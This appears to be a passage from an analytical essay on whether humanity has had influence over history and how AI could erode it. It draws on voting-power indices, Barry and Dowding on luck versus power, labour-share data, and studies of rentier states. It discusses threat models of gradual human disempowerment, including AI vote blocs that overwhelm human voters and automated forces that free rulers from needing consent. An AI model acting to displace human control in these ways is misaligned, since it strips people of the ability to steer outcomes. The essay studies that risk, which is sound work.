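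A critic could object that group dependence is too easy to find, because nearly everything in history would have gone differently if everyone alive had behaved differently. If the whole population of medieval Europe had walked into the sea and drowned, there would have been no Renaissance, but that is little evidence of anyone's influence over it. A test for group dependence therefore has to count only changes that people might realistically make, and it should take into account how many people would have to make them. An outcome that would change if a tenth of the population wanted something else depends on what people want far more than one that would change only if everybody did.

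The members of a group may also be unable to change together. Suppose that ten shopkeepers in a street would all like to close on Sundays, but each would lose customers to the others by closing alone. If they all closed, the street would be quiet on Sundays, so the outcome depends on what they jointly do. But wanting a free Sunday twice as much would not change what they do, as long as losing their customers would still be worse. The thirty coffee drinkers, by contrast, can each switch to tea without waiting for the others. If a newspaper story puts them all off coffee, the order will fall even though they have never met.

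An outcome can therefore depend on a group's wants without any coordination, provided people can safely act on those wants individually. If acting alone would harm them, they need some way to act together, such as an agreement among the shopkeepers or a law on Sunday trading, and this brings them closer to steering the outcome.

### What steering adds

In *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, Daniel Dennett wrote that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A child with a radio transmitter controls a model aeroplane in this sense until it flies out of range. Dennett used the definition to argue that the past does not control people, even if it caused everything they do, because it has no wants and gets no feedback from the present that would allow a correction.

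The political philosopher Philip Pettit makes a similar distinction in *On the People's Terms* (2012). To control a process, one must have influence over it and use that influence to give it a suitable direction. A heckler who shouts at a chess player may change the course of the game without giving it any direction. By the same reasoning, an electorate whose votes pushed policy one way and then another with no pattern would influence its government but not control it.

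Both definitions could apply to something as small as a toy or a single policy. Some people who write about the very long run use "deliberate steering" more ambitiously, to mean working on behalf of large-scale preferences with enough foresight to anticipate how new forces will arise and interact. If such efforts came to decide which forces shape the world, these writers would say that humanity had passed through a "Choice Transition". This would not require a single ruler, because many people with different preferences could manage it if they foresaw problems well enough and coordinated to avoid them. Humanity has some foresight, some preferences about the distant future and some ability to coordinate, but not enough of any of them. It put people on the moon and eradicated smallpox, but it did not deliberately bring about the world that people in the 1870s hoped to leave to their great-great-grandchildren.

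On all of these accounts, someone or something wants a result and can move the process toward it. The incoherence objection is well founded as long as nobody has been able to move history as a whole toward a result they wanted.

### Whether humanity can have goals of its own

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, disagree with the objection. They cite Lee as holding that people cannot lose control they never had, and they complain that most writers on losing control never define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. Winning a fair lottery once isn't control either, because the winner can't do it reliably. Because the definition excludes foregone conclusions, it requires a kind of counterfactual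 dependence.

One of their simpler examples is keeping an office within two degrees of 20°C. Somebody has to set the temperature and be able to reset it. There must be a working loop, in which a thermostat senses the temperature, determines whether heating is needed and turns it on or off. The heating must be powerful enough for the coldest days, a requirement they call "requisite variety". The parts must also not work against each other, as they would if a separate system were cooling the same room.

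Chin and colleagues apply this framework to individuals, organized groups such as companies, and then humanity. They grant that humanity has "no defined locus of authority", no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions, through culture, markets and competition among ideas. They still write that humanity has largely been in the driver's seat for most of history.

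They use mathematics as an example to support the idea of a goal that nobody set. No meeting of mathematicians ever set the goal of discovering mathematical truths, but an observer can reasonably infer it from what mathematicians do. The example works because the field also corrects itself. When someone finds a mistake in a published proof, other mathematicians try to repair it or stop relying on the result. And most mathematicians individually want to find out what is true, so the field's goal is close to one its members already have.

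Inferring goals from behaviour is far too weak a test of control without some evidence of correction. If an observer infers humanity's goals from whatever humanity ends up doing, humanity will appear to achieve its goals however history turns out. The observer could conclude from the spread of farming that humanity had wanted to farm, even though nothing reversed the spread when farming proved bad for the farmers' health.

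Chin and colleagues sometimes treat humanity's goals as whatever emerges, but they also worry that recommendation algorithms could make the emerging goals drift away from the ideals that humanity, on aggregate, would choose. That worry makes sense only if there is a standard apart from the emergent goals, and the natural candidate is what people want. In most of what they describe, then, the risk is that collective outcomes will depend less on what people want.

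Chin and colleagues' best example of control by humanity is the repair of the ozone layer. People detected that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, were thinning the layer, decided to ban them, and enforced the ban. The layer then gradually began to recover. This meets the definition of steering and counts against the claim that humanity has never steered anything. But governments did the steering, through treaties, so for this one purpose humanity did have something like a locus of authority. Chin and colleagues' definition applies to humanity where institutions give it a way of deciding, but is too broad to distinguish control from drift where goals merely emerge.

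### What the spread of farming depended on

Farming is a hard case for the inputs reply because people did all of it. By the NESS test, every community that cleared land and held it against foragers contributed to the outcome. The outcome also depended on human labour, but it is much less clear whether it depended on what people wanted.

A simple model helps. Suppose that there were 1,000 bands of foragers, and that farming would take over the region if even one of them took it up and kept at it, because that band would outgrow the others and push them off their land. Then farming spreads if

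band 1 farms, or band 2 farms, or … or band 1,000 farms.

If all the bands take it up, the Chockler–Halpern degree for each is 1/1,000, because the other 999 would have to refuse before any one band's choice became critical. The bands resemble Smith and Jones, whom other members of the organization could always replace.

In the model, 999 bands that detest farming cannot stop the one band that does not mind it, whereas six voters out of eleven can defeat a candidate they dislike. The outcome depends on people's wants only in that someone had to be willing, and it would have been the same under almost any combination of wants. To prevent it, every band and its descendants would have had to refuse farming for thousands of years. Farming also began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that willing communities were not rare.

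The model is cruder than what really happened, and it describes the outcome very broadly, as farming or no farming. What people planted, whom they traded with and which gods they thanked for the harvest may have depended much more on their wants. The details of an outcome can depend on human wants even when its general direction does not, and those details matter to the people living through it.

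In different circumstances, the outcome might also have depended more on what people wanted, even with nobody steering. Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders. Only the first two involve deliberate direction. If foragers could easily have defended their land against larger groups, those who preferred foraging could have continued. The mixture of farmers and foragers would then have reflected what each community wanted, even though no one had chosen that mixture.

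On the most plausible account, then, critics are right that nobody steered the spread of farming. They also seem right that the general direction of this change, one of the largest in history, depended very little on what most people wanted. This is consistent with premise 1 of the inputs reply, which is only that dependence without steering is possible. But it limits premise 2, because if every important outcome had been like the spread of farming, people would have contributed to history but had little influence over it.

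### Which of these humanity could lose

The loss cannot be mainly a loss of steering, because humanity has had so little of it. Losing the ability to repeat what people did for the ozone layer would be serious, but it is a smaller loss than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. The loss cannot be defined as one of contribution either, because people could still contribute after losing everything that the inputs reply is about.

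Suppose the eleven voters add machine votes to their elections, two at a time, and the machines always vote for Mr B, whatever the people want. The people also like Mr B and keep voting for him. At the start, any six of them could have defeated him by switching to Mr G. With four machine votes it would take eight of them, with eight machine votes it would take ten, and with ten machine votes all eleven would have to switch. With twelve machine votes, Mr B wins by 12 to 11 even if every person votes against him.

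Mr B wins all of these elections unanimously. Each person still contributes to his victory by the NESS test, because each vote belongs to some set of twelve that is just large enough to elect him. Each person also still has a positive degree of responsibility, though it has fallen from 1/6 to 1/12. The formula gives this result because it allows changes to the machines' votes as well as to people's. But the people, taken together, can no longer get a different result by wanting one. Nobody else has gained control of the committee either, since the machines have no aim and would not respond if Mr B turned out badly. Chin and colleagues make the same point about AI, that people can lose control without any machine gaining it.

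A country that abolishes elections takes something from each of its citizens, even if no election there was ever decided by one vote. Each citizen belonged to groups that could have changed the government by voting, and no group can do so any longer. The same reasoning answers the possible objection that no individual voter has lost anything because no single vote could have changed a unanimous result.

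For the inputs reply to hold, then, outcomes must come to depend less on what people as a group want and judge. This loss can be a matter of degree, as it was while the machine votes were increasing. It can happen only where outcomes depended on people's wants and judgments in the first place. If competition had already made most people's wants irrelevant to some outcome, as it may have done with the spread of farming, AI could take away very little of this kind of influence.

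## Getting what one wants with and without influence

People often get what they want without affecting the outcome. A farmer who hopes for rain may get it, and a minister's friends may like every law the minister passes. The inputs reply is that outcomes have depended on what people wanted, so evidence that people mostly got what they wanted is not enough to support it.

### Barry's question

The political philosopher Brian Barry (a different writer from the Barry who wrote about the tradition of spontaneous order) asked in a 1980 article, "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions. Luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. The two together make up a person's success, the probability of getting the outcome they want:

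success = luck + decisiveness.

For Barry, power depends on how much opposition someone could overcome. Someone whose neighbours always agree with them will be very successful, but their success doesn't show what would happen in a quarrel. Lukes and Haglund give an example: if Mexico's interests coincide more closely than Costa Rica's with those of the United States, that makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful. Such luck can end, as it did for the Taliban, whose interests were compatible enough with American ones for a while.

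The political theorist Keith Dowding developed the idea further in *Rational Choice and Political Power*. He argues that many groups with a reputation for power are merely lucky, and that their luck is systematic. They get what they want without having to act because of their position in society. This has little to do with chance because, as he told New Philosopher, the way resources and preferences are arranged means that some people tend to get things anyway.

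Dowding's main example is the owners of capital. Where parties compete for votes, politicians cannot accept the short-term economic damage of a move to socialism, so the owners keep their position without doing anything. Dowding allows that they may be powerful as well as lucky. Under the test he proposes, owners who are only lucky will be unable to respond when somebody challenges their interests.

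### How often one vote matters

Committees are a good setting for quantifying Barry's terms, because their rules determine exactly how votes produce an outcome. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the usual measure of voting power to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist who was considering how nations should vote in the new United Nations. Hardly anyone noticed the paper, and in the 1960s the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented much of it while criticizing weighted voting in the United States.

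To compute the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, one lists every possible pattern of yes and no votes. A voter is decisive in a pattern if changing that one vote, and no other, would change the result. With N voters there are 2^N patterns, so

decisiveness = (number of patterns in which the voter is decisive) / 2^N.

This is also the probability of being decisive if every voter decides by tossing a fair coin. On the same assumption, there is a simple relation between decisiveness and success. A decisive voter always gets the result they voted for. When a voter is not decisive, the others settle the matter, and since their coins have nothing to do with this voter's coin, the result suits the voter half the time. Writing D for decisiveness,

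success = D + (1 − D)/2 = 1/2 + D/2.

The term (1 − D)/2 is luck, if luck means getting the result one voted for without being decisive. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) uses this version of Barry's equation, as do the figures below. Barry's own definitions, taken literally, divide success differently between luck and decisiveness. Someone who stays at home gets the result they want half the time, so luck would be 1/2 and decisiveness only D/2, the quantity Penrose first defined as voting power.

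### A committee with a growing bloc

Suppose five people each have one vote on every motion. An AI system controls a bloc of w further votes, which it casts all the same way. A motion passes if it receives more than half of the 5 + w votes. Each person and the bloc vote yes or no at random, independently of one another.

| Bloc's votes (w) | Votes needed | Each person's decisiveness | Luck | Success | What the five can do if united |
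|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | pass or block any motion |
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 5/32, about 0.156 | 0.422 | 0.578 | pass or block any motion |
| 5 | 6 of 10 | 1/32, about 0.031 | 0.484 | 0.516 | block any motion, pass none alone |
| 6 | 6 of 11 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |

With no bloc, a person is decisive when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of 16 patterns. With a bloc of three, a person is decisive when the other yes votes add up to exactly four. This happens in 5 of 32 patterns, four in which the bloc and one other person vote yes and one in which the bloc votes no and the other four people all vote yes. With a bloc of five, a person is decisive only when the bloc votes yes and the other four people vote no, which is 1 of 32 patterns. A bloc of six decides every vote alone.

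A bloc's influence grows much faster than its number of votes. With three votes out of eight, the AI system is decisive in 25 of the 32 ways in which the five people can vote, because its votes all go the same way and the people's tend to cancel out. Penrose had already studied such "resolute" blocs among voters who choose at random.

When voters lose influence, their success (how often they get the result they want) falls much less than their decisiveness (how often their vote decides the result), because they still sometimes get what they want by luck. This is little reassurance, since a spectator who had no vote and chose a side by tossing a coin would also get the preferred result half the time. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (Kirsch, 2017) gives one half as the success rate of a voter whose vote never counts.

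The last column changes differently from the others. At w = 3 each person has lost more than half of their decisiveness, but the five together can still do everything they could before, though passing a motion that the bloc opposes now takes all five. At w = 5 they keep a veto but need the bloc's support to change anything. One more vote for the bloc removes the veto too. Individual decisiveness falls only from 1/32 to 0 at that last step, so someone who watched only that measure might think little had happened.

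### A bloc that follows people and a bloc that agrees with them

So far, the bloc has voted at random. Suppose instead that it has six votes and always votes the way most of the five people do. The human majority then wins every time, and each person's success returns to 0.6875.

On the definition above, each person's decisiveness is still 0, because that definition holds all other votes fixed, including the bloc's. But if one person in a 3–2 majority changes sides, the bloc changes sides too, which changes the result. If we count the bloc's response, each person's decisiveness returns to 0.375. This is the better way to count for the inputs reply, because the bloc's response is one of the effects of the person's vote, and a test of whether an outcome depends on something should include that thing's effects.

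Now suppose the bloc has a fixed aim of keeping the public library open longer. Every motion proposes longer hours, and the bloc always votes yes. All five people happen to want longer hours, so they get what they want every time. Their success is 1, higher than in any row of the table, but the outcomes don't depend on what they want. If they all came to want shorter hours, the library would go on extending its hours and their success would fall to 0.

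A process tracks people's wants if its output would change when those wants changed. The bloc that follows the majority tracks what the five people want, while the bloc with a fixed aim only agrees with them. As long as everyone wants longer hours, the two committees would have identical minutes, with every vote recorded as 11 to 0. To tell the committees apart, an observer would have to wait for people to change their minds or find out how the bloc decides.

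Tracking is still weaker than power. For Dowding, someone's power is what they could get if everyone else's preferences were different. If the six-vote bloc lost interest in following the majority, the five people could not make it start again. Their wants affect the outcome today only because the bloc continues to respond to them.

### Whether implicit alignment was only luck

Dowding's idea suggests an uncomfortable description of implicit alignment, which is that people have been systematically lucky to live in societies that needed them.

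Suppose a dictatorship builds schools because its factories need workers who can read. Parents want schools, and they get them without influencing the government. If they stopped caring about reading, it would build the schools anyway, and if it bought machines that could run the factories without workers, it might close the schools however much the parents wanted them. On this view, AI would end a long-standing coincidence of interests. People would not lose influence, because they had none to begin with, but the change could still be a disaster for them.

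The opposite answer is that being needed gives people something to withhold. The factory workers can slow down, emigrate or riot, and a government that fears this may lower the price of bread before anyone has done anything. This is more than luck, even though the workers get cheap bread without trying, because the government chose bread in response to what they wanted. It would have tried something else if they had been angry about housing. The workers also pass Dowding's test, because they could respond to a challenge. Dowding himself remarks that politicians may avoid harming business "lest businessmen do intervene".

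Brian Barry's later work supports this second answer. In *Capitalists rule ok?* (2002), he argued that if voters have power over politicians and consumers have power over producers, then owners of capital have power over governments, even if nobody sees the owners do anything. Dowding disagreed, and Barry replied in *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003) that only arbitrary limits on the concept of power could deny that consumers collectively have power over producers. If shoppers have power over bakers because they buy the bread they like, without trying to govern the bakery trade, then much implicit alignment also counts as power.

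Lukes and Haglund go further and object to the idea of systematic luck itself. A single match between someone's interests and an outcome may be luck, they argue, but a match that continues for generations needs an explanation, which calling it luck does not supply. They point out that Scandinavian countries distribute income very differently from other capitalist countries, so the position of capitalists depends partly on political choices. This is a fair criticism of the word "luck", but it gives only limited support to the inputs reply, because Lukes and Haglund want a wide notion of power that can serve a person's interests independently of what that person wants. An arrangement could therefore count as power in their sense without responding to what anyone wants.

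The two answers seem to be right about different cases. The parents got schools by luck, while the workers got cheap bread through influence, though the government provided both because it needed labour. Machines that made the workers unnecessary could remove both at once, but only the loss of the bread would support the claim that people lost influence. Implicit alignment was therefore more than luck wherever people could make trouble for those who ignored them, or where sellers had to please them to make a sale. To find out how often this was true, we would have to study real economies and governments rather than definitions.

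### Influence as a share of effort

An early proposal for measuring the loss does not use votes. Katja Grace (2014) ran the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which was discussing a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that surpass human intelligence. She asked whether humans could keep control of an economy that doubled in size within weeks. A commenter objected that nobody controls the economy now, and mentioned the decline of central planning in the 1980s.

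Grace replied that she usually pictures many fairly goal-directed people with different amounts of influence, plus a lot of noise that interferes with their efforts. She said people could lose control in two ways. The noise could overwhelm their decisions, so that most of what happens is unintended, and she conceded that they already lack control in this sense. Or their influence could become a very small fraction of all goal-directed effort. She compared these to losing control of one's own life by being disorganized or by selling one's time to an employer.

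This anticipates the inputs reply by more than ten years. As a measure, the proposal amounts to

human share = human effort / (human effort + machine effort).

The human share of effort is a measure that applies even to an entire economy, which has no list of voters and no quota. But effort has no obvious unit, and even where there is one, the share can be a poor guide to influence. In the committee with a six-vote bloc, the five people hold 5 of the 11 votes, or 45 per cent, and can change nothing. Suppose a second bloc of six is added that always votes against the first. The people now hold only 5 of 17 votes, or 29 per cent. A motion needs nine votes, and one of the blocs always supplies six, so any three people can carry it. The people's share has fallen, but each person's decisiveness has returned to 0.375, the same as if there were no machines.

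Calculating the human share also requires classifying effort by whose goals it serves. The bloc that follows the human majority casts more votes than the people do, but its votes add to the people's influence. Real AI agents that act on someone's instructions raise the same difficulty. A falling human share is therefore better treated as a warning than as a measure of influence.

### What the indices leave out

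The Penrose–Banzhaf measure assumes that people vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) presents this as a deliberate abstraction from voters' preferences. The abstraction makes sense for judging a constitution before anyone knows what its voters will want, but it is awkward for the inputs reply, which concerns the effect of what people actually want. Penrose admitted that the assumption does not fit the facts closely, but thought that an elected representative's future decisions are so hard to predict that voting is more random than it looks. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, hold that any such assessment needs to describe how voters behave as well as the voting rule.

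The assumption makes a large difference. Kirsch also considers voters who share a common mood, which sets the probability that each person votes yes on a given motion, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. In a committee of five with no bloc, success rises to 0.8 and decisiveness falls to 0.2. The contrast grows with the number of voters. Among 1,001 independent voters, each succeeds about 51 per cent of the time and is decisive about 2.5 per cent of the time. If they share a mood, each succeeds about 75 per cent of the time but is decisive only once in 1,001 votes. Like-minded people can thus be very successful even though each of them almost never makes a difference. They can be like-minded in this way without conferring. *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters* (Klößner and Schmidtchen, 2013) shows that the range of possible situations can by itself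 make the votes of independent voters correlate.

Correlation also makes it hard to infer influence from results. An observer might compare how often motions pass when one person votes yes with how often they pass when that person votes no. In the five-person committee with independent votes, the figures are 11/16 and 5/16, and the gap of 0.375 equals the person's decisiveness. If the five share a mood, the figures are 0.8 and 0.2. The gap of 0.6 is three times the person's decisiveness in this case, because a yes vote is partly a sign that the others are also inclined to vote yes. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) makes the general point that two common definitions of influence agree when votes are independent and usually differ when they are not. Anyone who tried to infer human influence over an economy from how often people get what they want would face the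 same difficulty.

Measures such as the Penrose–Banzhaf score miss some features of influence even when votes are independent. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) notes that such measures count only full decisiveness, and proposes one that also counts partial efficacy. A landslide therefore adds nothing to any voter's Penrose–Banzhaf score, although each winning voter still has some degree of responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense. A single figure also does not distinguish the power to pass a motion from the power to block one. *Success versus decisiveness* illustrates this with a unanimity rule. If five people vote at random under this rule, a no voter always succeeds, while a yes voter succeeds one time in sixteen.

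The indices still work well for some purposes. Hoerner, Mayer and Napel (2025) find that the traditional ones approximate success well in weighted committees, including when applied to large shareholders voting in corporations. But committees in the standard theory can only accept or reject somebody else's proposals, and *Success versus decisiveness* criticizes the literature for usually playing this down. Suppose that the AI system in the example has no votes but writes every motion. Each of the five people still has a decisiveness of 0.375, and together they can reject anything they dislike. But if they want a swimming pool and the system only proposes car parks, they will never get to vote for a pool.

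## Labour, spending and consent as inputs to markets and states

The second premise of the inputs reply, that outcomes have depended on people, needs historical evidence. The most useful cases are those where people's spending, work or obedience changed, or where rulers came to need people more or less.

### How spending changes what is produced

Kulveit and colleagues use the coffee trade to illustrate an economy in which people mostly produce things for other people. If customers in many towns switch to tea, importers are left with unsold beans and offer growers less for the next crop. The growers with the highest costs lose money first, and some plant something else. Tea sellers earn more, which draws land, workers and loans into tea. The shift takes time, since a coffee bush needs three or four years to bear fruit, but eventually the world grows less coffee because people want less of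 it.

Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004) looked for such a response in the drug industry. In *Market Size in Innovation*, they used the ageing of the large American generation born after the Second World War, which shrank the market for drugs that young people take and enlarged the market for drugs that middle-aged people take. When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1 per cent, about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs of that type appeared. Ageing comes close to the clean intervention that Woodward asks for, because drug discoveries did not cause these people to be born when they were. Using sales from many countries, Dubois and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* that the same growth in the market produces only about a quarter of 1 per cent more new drugs. Both estimates are positive, so the evidence supports dependence on customers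 but leaves its strength uncertain.

### What happens when workers are missing

People can also influence production by withholding their work. How much this achieves depends on what employers can do without the missing workers.

In 1964, the United States ended the bracero programme, under which Mexicans came to do seasonal farm work. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) compared states that had relied heavily on these workers with states that had hired few or none. Almost half a million workers had gone, but farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost them. Tomato growers switched to harvesting machines. For crops that machines couldn't pick, farmers tended to cut production.

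The loss of labour clearly changed what farms produced and how they produced it. But it gave the remaining workers no measurable gain in pay, because farmers could replace the missing workers or shrink the crop. (The braceros had not chosen to leave, so this was not a strike, but a strike by the same workers would have met the same machines.)

### Why a share of income is not a measure of influence

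Kulveit and colleagues support their picture of the economy by noting that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP) and that payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

The consumption figure is still roughly right. Household spending ran at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCEC)* (2026). Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* lists $33.0 trillion for the whole economy, so household spending made up 67.6 per cent of it.

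The labour figure is badly out of date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports a labour share of 53.0 per cent for the same quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives a lower figure because it measures employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. The two measures treat the self-employed differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. The decline is real, but most of it predates current AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001.

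Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) calls the labour share a barometer of who has the upper hand, labour or capital. It does contain some information about dependence. If firms pay workers what the last hour of work adds to output, then

labour share = (percentage change in output) / (percentage change in hours worked).

With a labour share of 53 per cent, output would fall by about 0.53 per cent if everybody worked 1 per cent less. The share measures the effect of a small change in labour, but it can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change, which is often what a group's influence depends on.

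Suppose a firm has ten vans, and each van needs a driver. The drivers may earn 20 per cent of the firm's income if drivers are plentiful and 80 per cent if they are scarce. In both cases, deliveries stop if all the drivers stop working. Now suppose the firm buys ten self-driving vans and keeps them in reserve until the drivers' contract runs out. The drivers still earn the same share of income, but a strike could no longer stop any deliveries.

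The labour share can fall while workers' wages rise, because it falls when productivity, prices or both grow faster than wages (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026). The bank also finds that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier ones, both in how it moved over the business cycle and in how much of it came from shifts of activity within the economy.

The consumption share has similar problems. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), it is 81.8 per cent for 1932, in the depths of the Great Depression. It was that high because investment had fallen even more than consumer spending, not because consumers had become more powerful. By 1941, when the government was buying weapons, the share had fallen to 62.7 per cent. The official total also includes medical care that the government pays for and the rent that homeowners are assumed to pay themselves.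 The share also does not show how consumers came to want what they bought, which advertising may have influenced.

Both shares are therefore better evidence of participation than of dependence. Studies like Acemoglu and Linn's, which test whether production changes when the population changes, are more relevant to premise 2.

### Rulers and the consent they need

Étienne de La Boétie wrote the classic account of how governments depend on the people under them while he was a French law student. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, from around 1550, he asks how one man can rule over a million. He answers that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, so he must rely on his subjects to spy on and beat one another. They can therefore bring him down without attacking him if they stop supporting him.

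La Boétie also explains why this seldom happens. Habit and self-interest account for much of it. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit from serving those six, and six thousand profit from serving the six hundred. Even when an outcome depends on everybody's consent, people may not dare to withdraw it, because someone who stops obeying alone is likely to go to prison. The shopkeeper who closes alone on Sundays faces the same problem with a lighter penalty, the loss of customers.

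David Hume reached a similar view in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He reasoned that because the governed are always stronger than their governors, government must rest on opinion, meaning people's beliefs about their interests and about who has a right to rule. He allowed that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but said that he had to lead his own guards by their opinion. So a ruler always needs some people's consent, but perhaps only that of a few thousand armed men.

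Consent in this sense is a cause of government but may do nothing to justify it. Hume himself denied that ordinary people consent to their government merely by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Even so, their obedience helps to sustain the government.

Whether disobedience can stop a ruler depends heavily on who disobeys. In March 1920, right-wing officers and politicians seized Berlin and put Wolfgang Kapp in charge. Around twelve million workers went on strike, many senior civil servants refused to take his orders, and the central bank refused him money. He gave up after four days. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government removed him and found other commanders who would. It needed soldiers to obey but did not need Xu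 in particular, much as the criminal organization in Mackie's example did not need Smith or Jones.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to matter here because police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government must avoid doing too much harm to the people it recruits them from. A government with automated forces would face neither limit, so the sultan in Hume's example would not need to persuade even his guards.

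### Taxes, soldiers and bargaining

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers needed money and men from their subjects to fight wars, and that this need could lead to lasting rights for those subjects. When rulers tried to take what they needed, people hid their goods, rioted or refused to serve. Many rulers found it easier to bargain, and the bargains left behind parliaments, courts and eventually public services. None of these rulers was trying to build a representative state, so Tilly's account is another example of an order that nobody designed.

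The bargains varied with what rulers needed and who had it. Where trade was heavy, rulers negotiated with merchants who could move their money elsewhere. In Russia, where there was little trade, the tsars gave landlords power over the peasants in return for service. Peasants supplied the soldiers and much of the revenue but had little part in the bargain.

In *Of Rule and Revenue*, Margaret Levi (1988) assumes that rulers want as much revenue as they can get, but are limited by their bargaining power, the cost of collection and the need to think about the future. No state can afford an inspector for every taxpayer, so states rely on what Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to pay but know that they may be punished if they don't. People are more willing to pay when they think that the ruler keeps promises and that others are paying too. A ruler who cheats them has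 to spend more on collection and raises less revenue. Because rulers can anticipate these losses, taxpayers can influence them without meeting to coordinate.

### Duvenaud's claim about being needed

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud says that people already have very little control over their states, most obviously in North Korea, where they would have changed their government long ago if they had even a little say. He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three hundred years because they needed them ("Life can only get so bad when you're needed"), and because freedom, private property and self-determination proved the most effective way to achieve growth.

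This version concedes a lot to the incoherence objection, since it treats even voting as a minor form of influence. It also combines the familiar explanation, that people who were needed could make trouble, with a second one, that countries with free citizens became richer and stronger, so their institutions survived and spread. On the second explanation, people's freedom sounds more like Dowding's systematic luck than like influence, since servitude might have spread instead if it had been more productive. But once people were free, they could act on their own wants, and many smaller outcomes then depended on those wants.

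Being needed has not always led to good treatment. Cotton planters in the American South kept people enslaved because they needed their labour. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar pointed out that when land is plentiful and workers are scarce, landowners have a strong motive to stop workers from leaving. Labour became scarce across much of Europe after the Black Death in the fourteenth century, but the results differed. In England, wages rose despite Parliament's attempts to hold them down by law, and serfdom gradually died out, while landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened serfdom over the following centuries.

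The difference seems to depend on whether people could withhold what others needed from them. Workers who can move to the next village have much more bargaining power than workers whose landlord can drag them back. Duvenaud's sentence may still be true of workers who can't leave, since the landlord needs them alive and able to work. But North Korea also needs its people, and the minimum standard of living there is very low.

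Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the need for educated citizens helped push the autocracies of South Korea and Taiwan toward democracy. They also cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan for the view that states built schools because they depended on their people. But Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) argues that many governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars, hoping to teach the poor to obey. If so, ordinary people's willingness to rebel did change policy, but not in the way the rebels wanted.

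### Oil states

Governments that live on oil money need little tax from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues treat these "rentier states" as a preview of states that live on taxes from AI companies. If a government's need for taxes gives its citizens influence, countries should be less democratic when their rulers have oil.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) tested whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted how democratic its government was five years later. He used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, with governments scored from 0 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). He accounted for income, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the share of Muslims in the population and the country's earlier score. Countries with more oil exports tended to score lower. Reliance on oil at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait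 in 1995 would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points, and the effect also appeared outside the Middle East.

Ross considered three explanations and found some evidence for each. Oil money might let a government keep taxes low and buy support, it might pay for a stronger police force and army, or it might bring wealth without the education and specialized work that often accompany it. Only the first explanation is about taxes, but in all three the government can do without something people would otherwise supply, or can overcome their refusal to supply it.

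Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disputed the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They objected that Ross was largely comparing different countries, which differ in many ways besides oil. A country may have had a weak state or a powerful monarchy long before anyone drilled there, and a badly run country may rely on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. Using data going back to 1800, they followed each country over time. They also used similar countries without oil or minerals to estimate how resource-rich countries might have developed without them. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more autocratic, and in many of their tests it was associated with slightly more democracy.

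Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They agreed there may have been no such effect before the 1970s, but found a pronounced one from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Then governments took over the industry, and the money went to the rulers.

If Andersen and Ross are right, their pattern fits the inputs reply well, because oil in the ground doesn't free a ruler from taxpayers until the ruler gets the money. But the support is limited, because they proposed the break after seeing no effect in the longer record, and the years since 1980 include a worldwide wave of democratization whose causes may have had little to do with oil. Their finding also concerns countries that failed to become democratic, so it doesn't show that democracies collapse when they stop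 needing taxpayers. Norway was a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and still is one.

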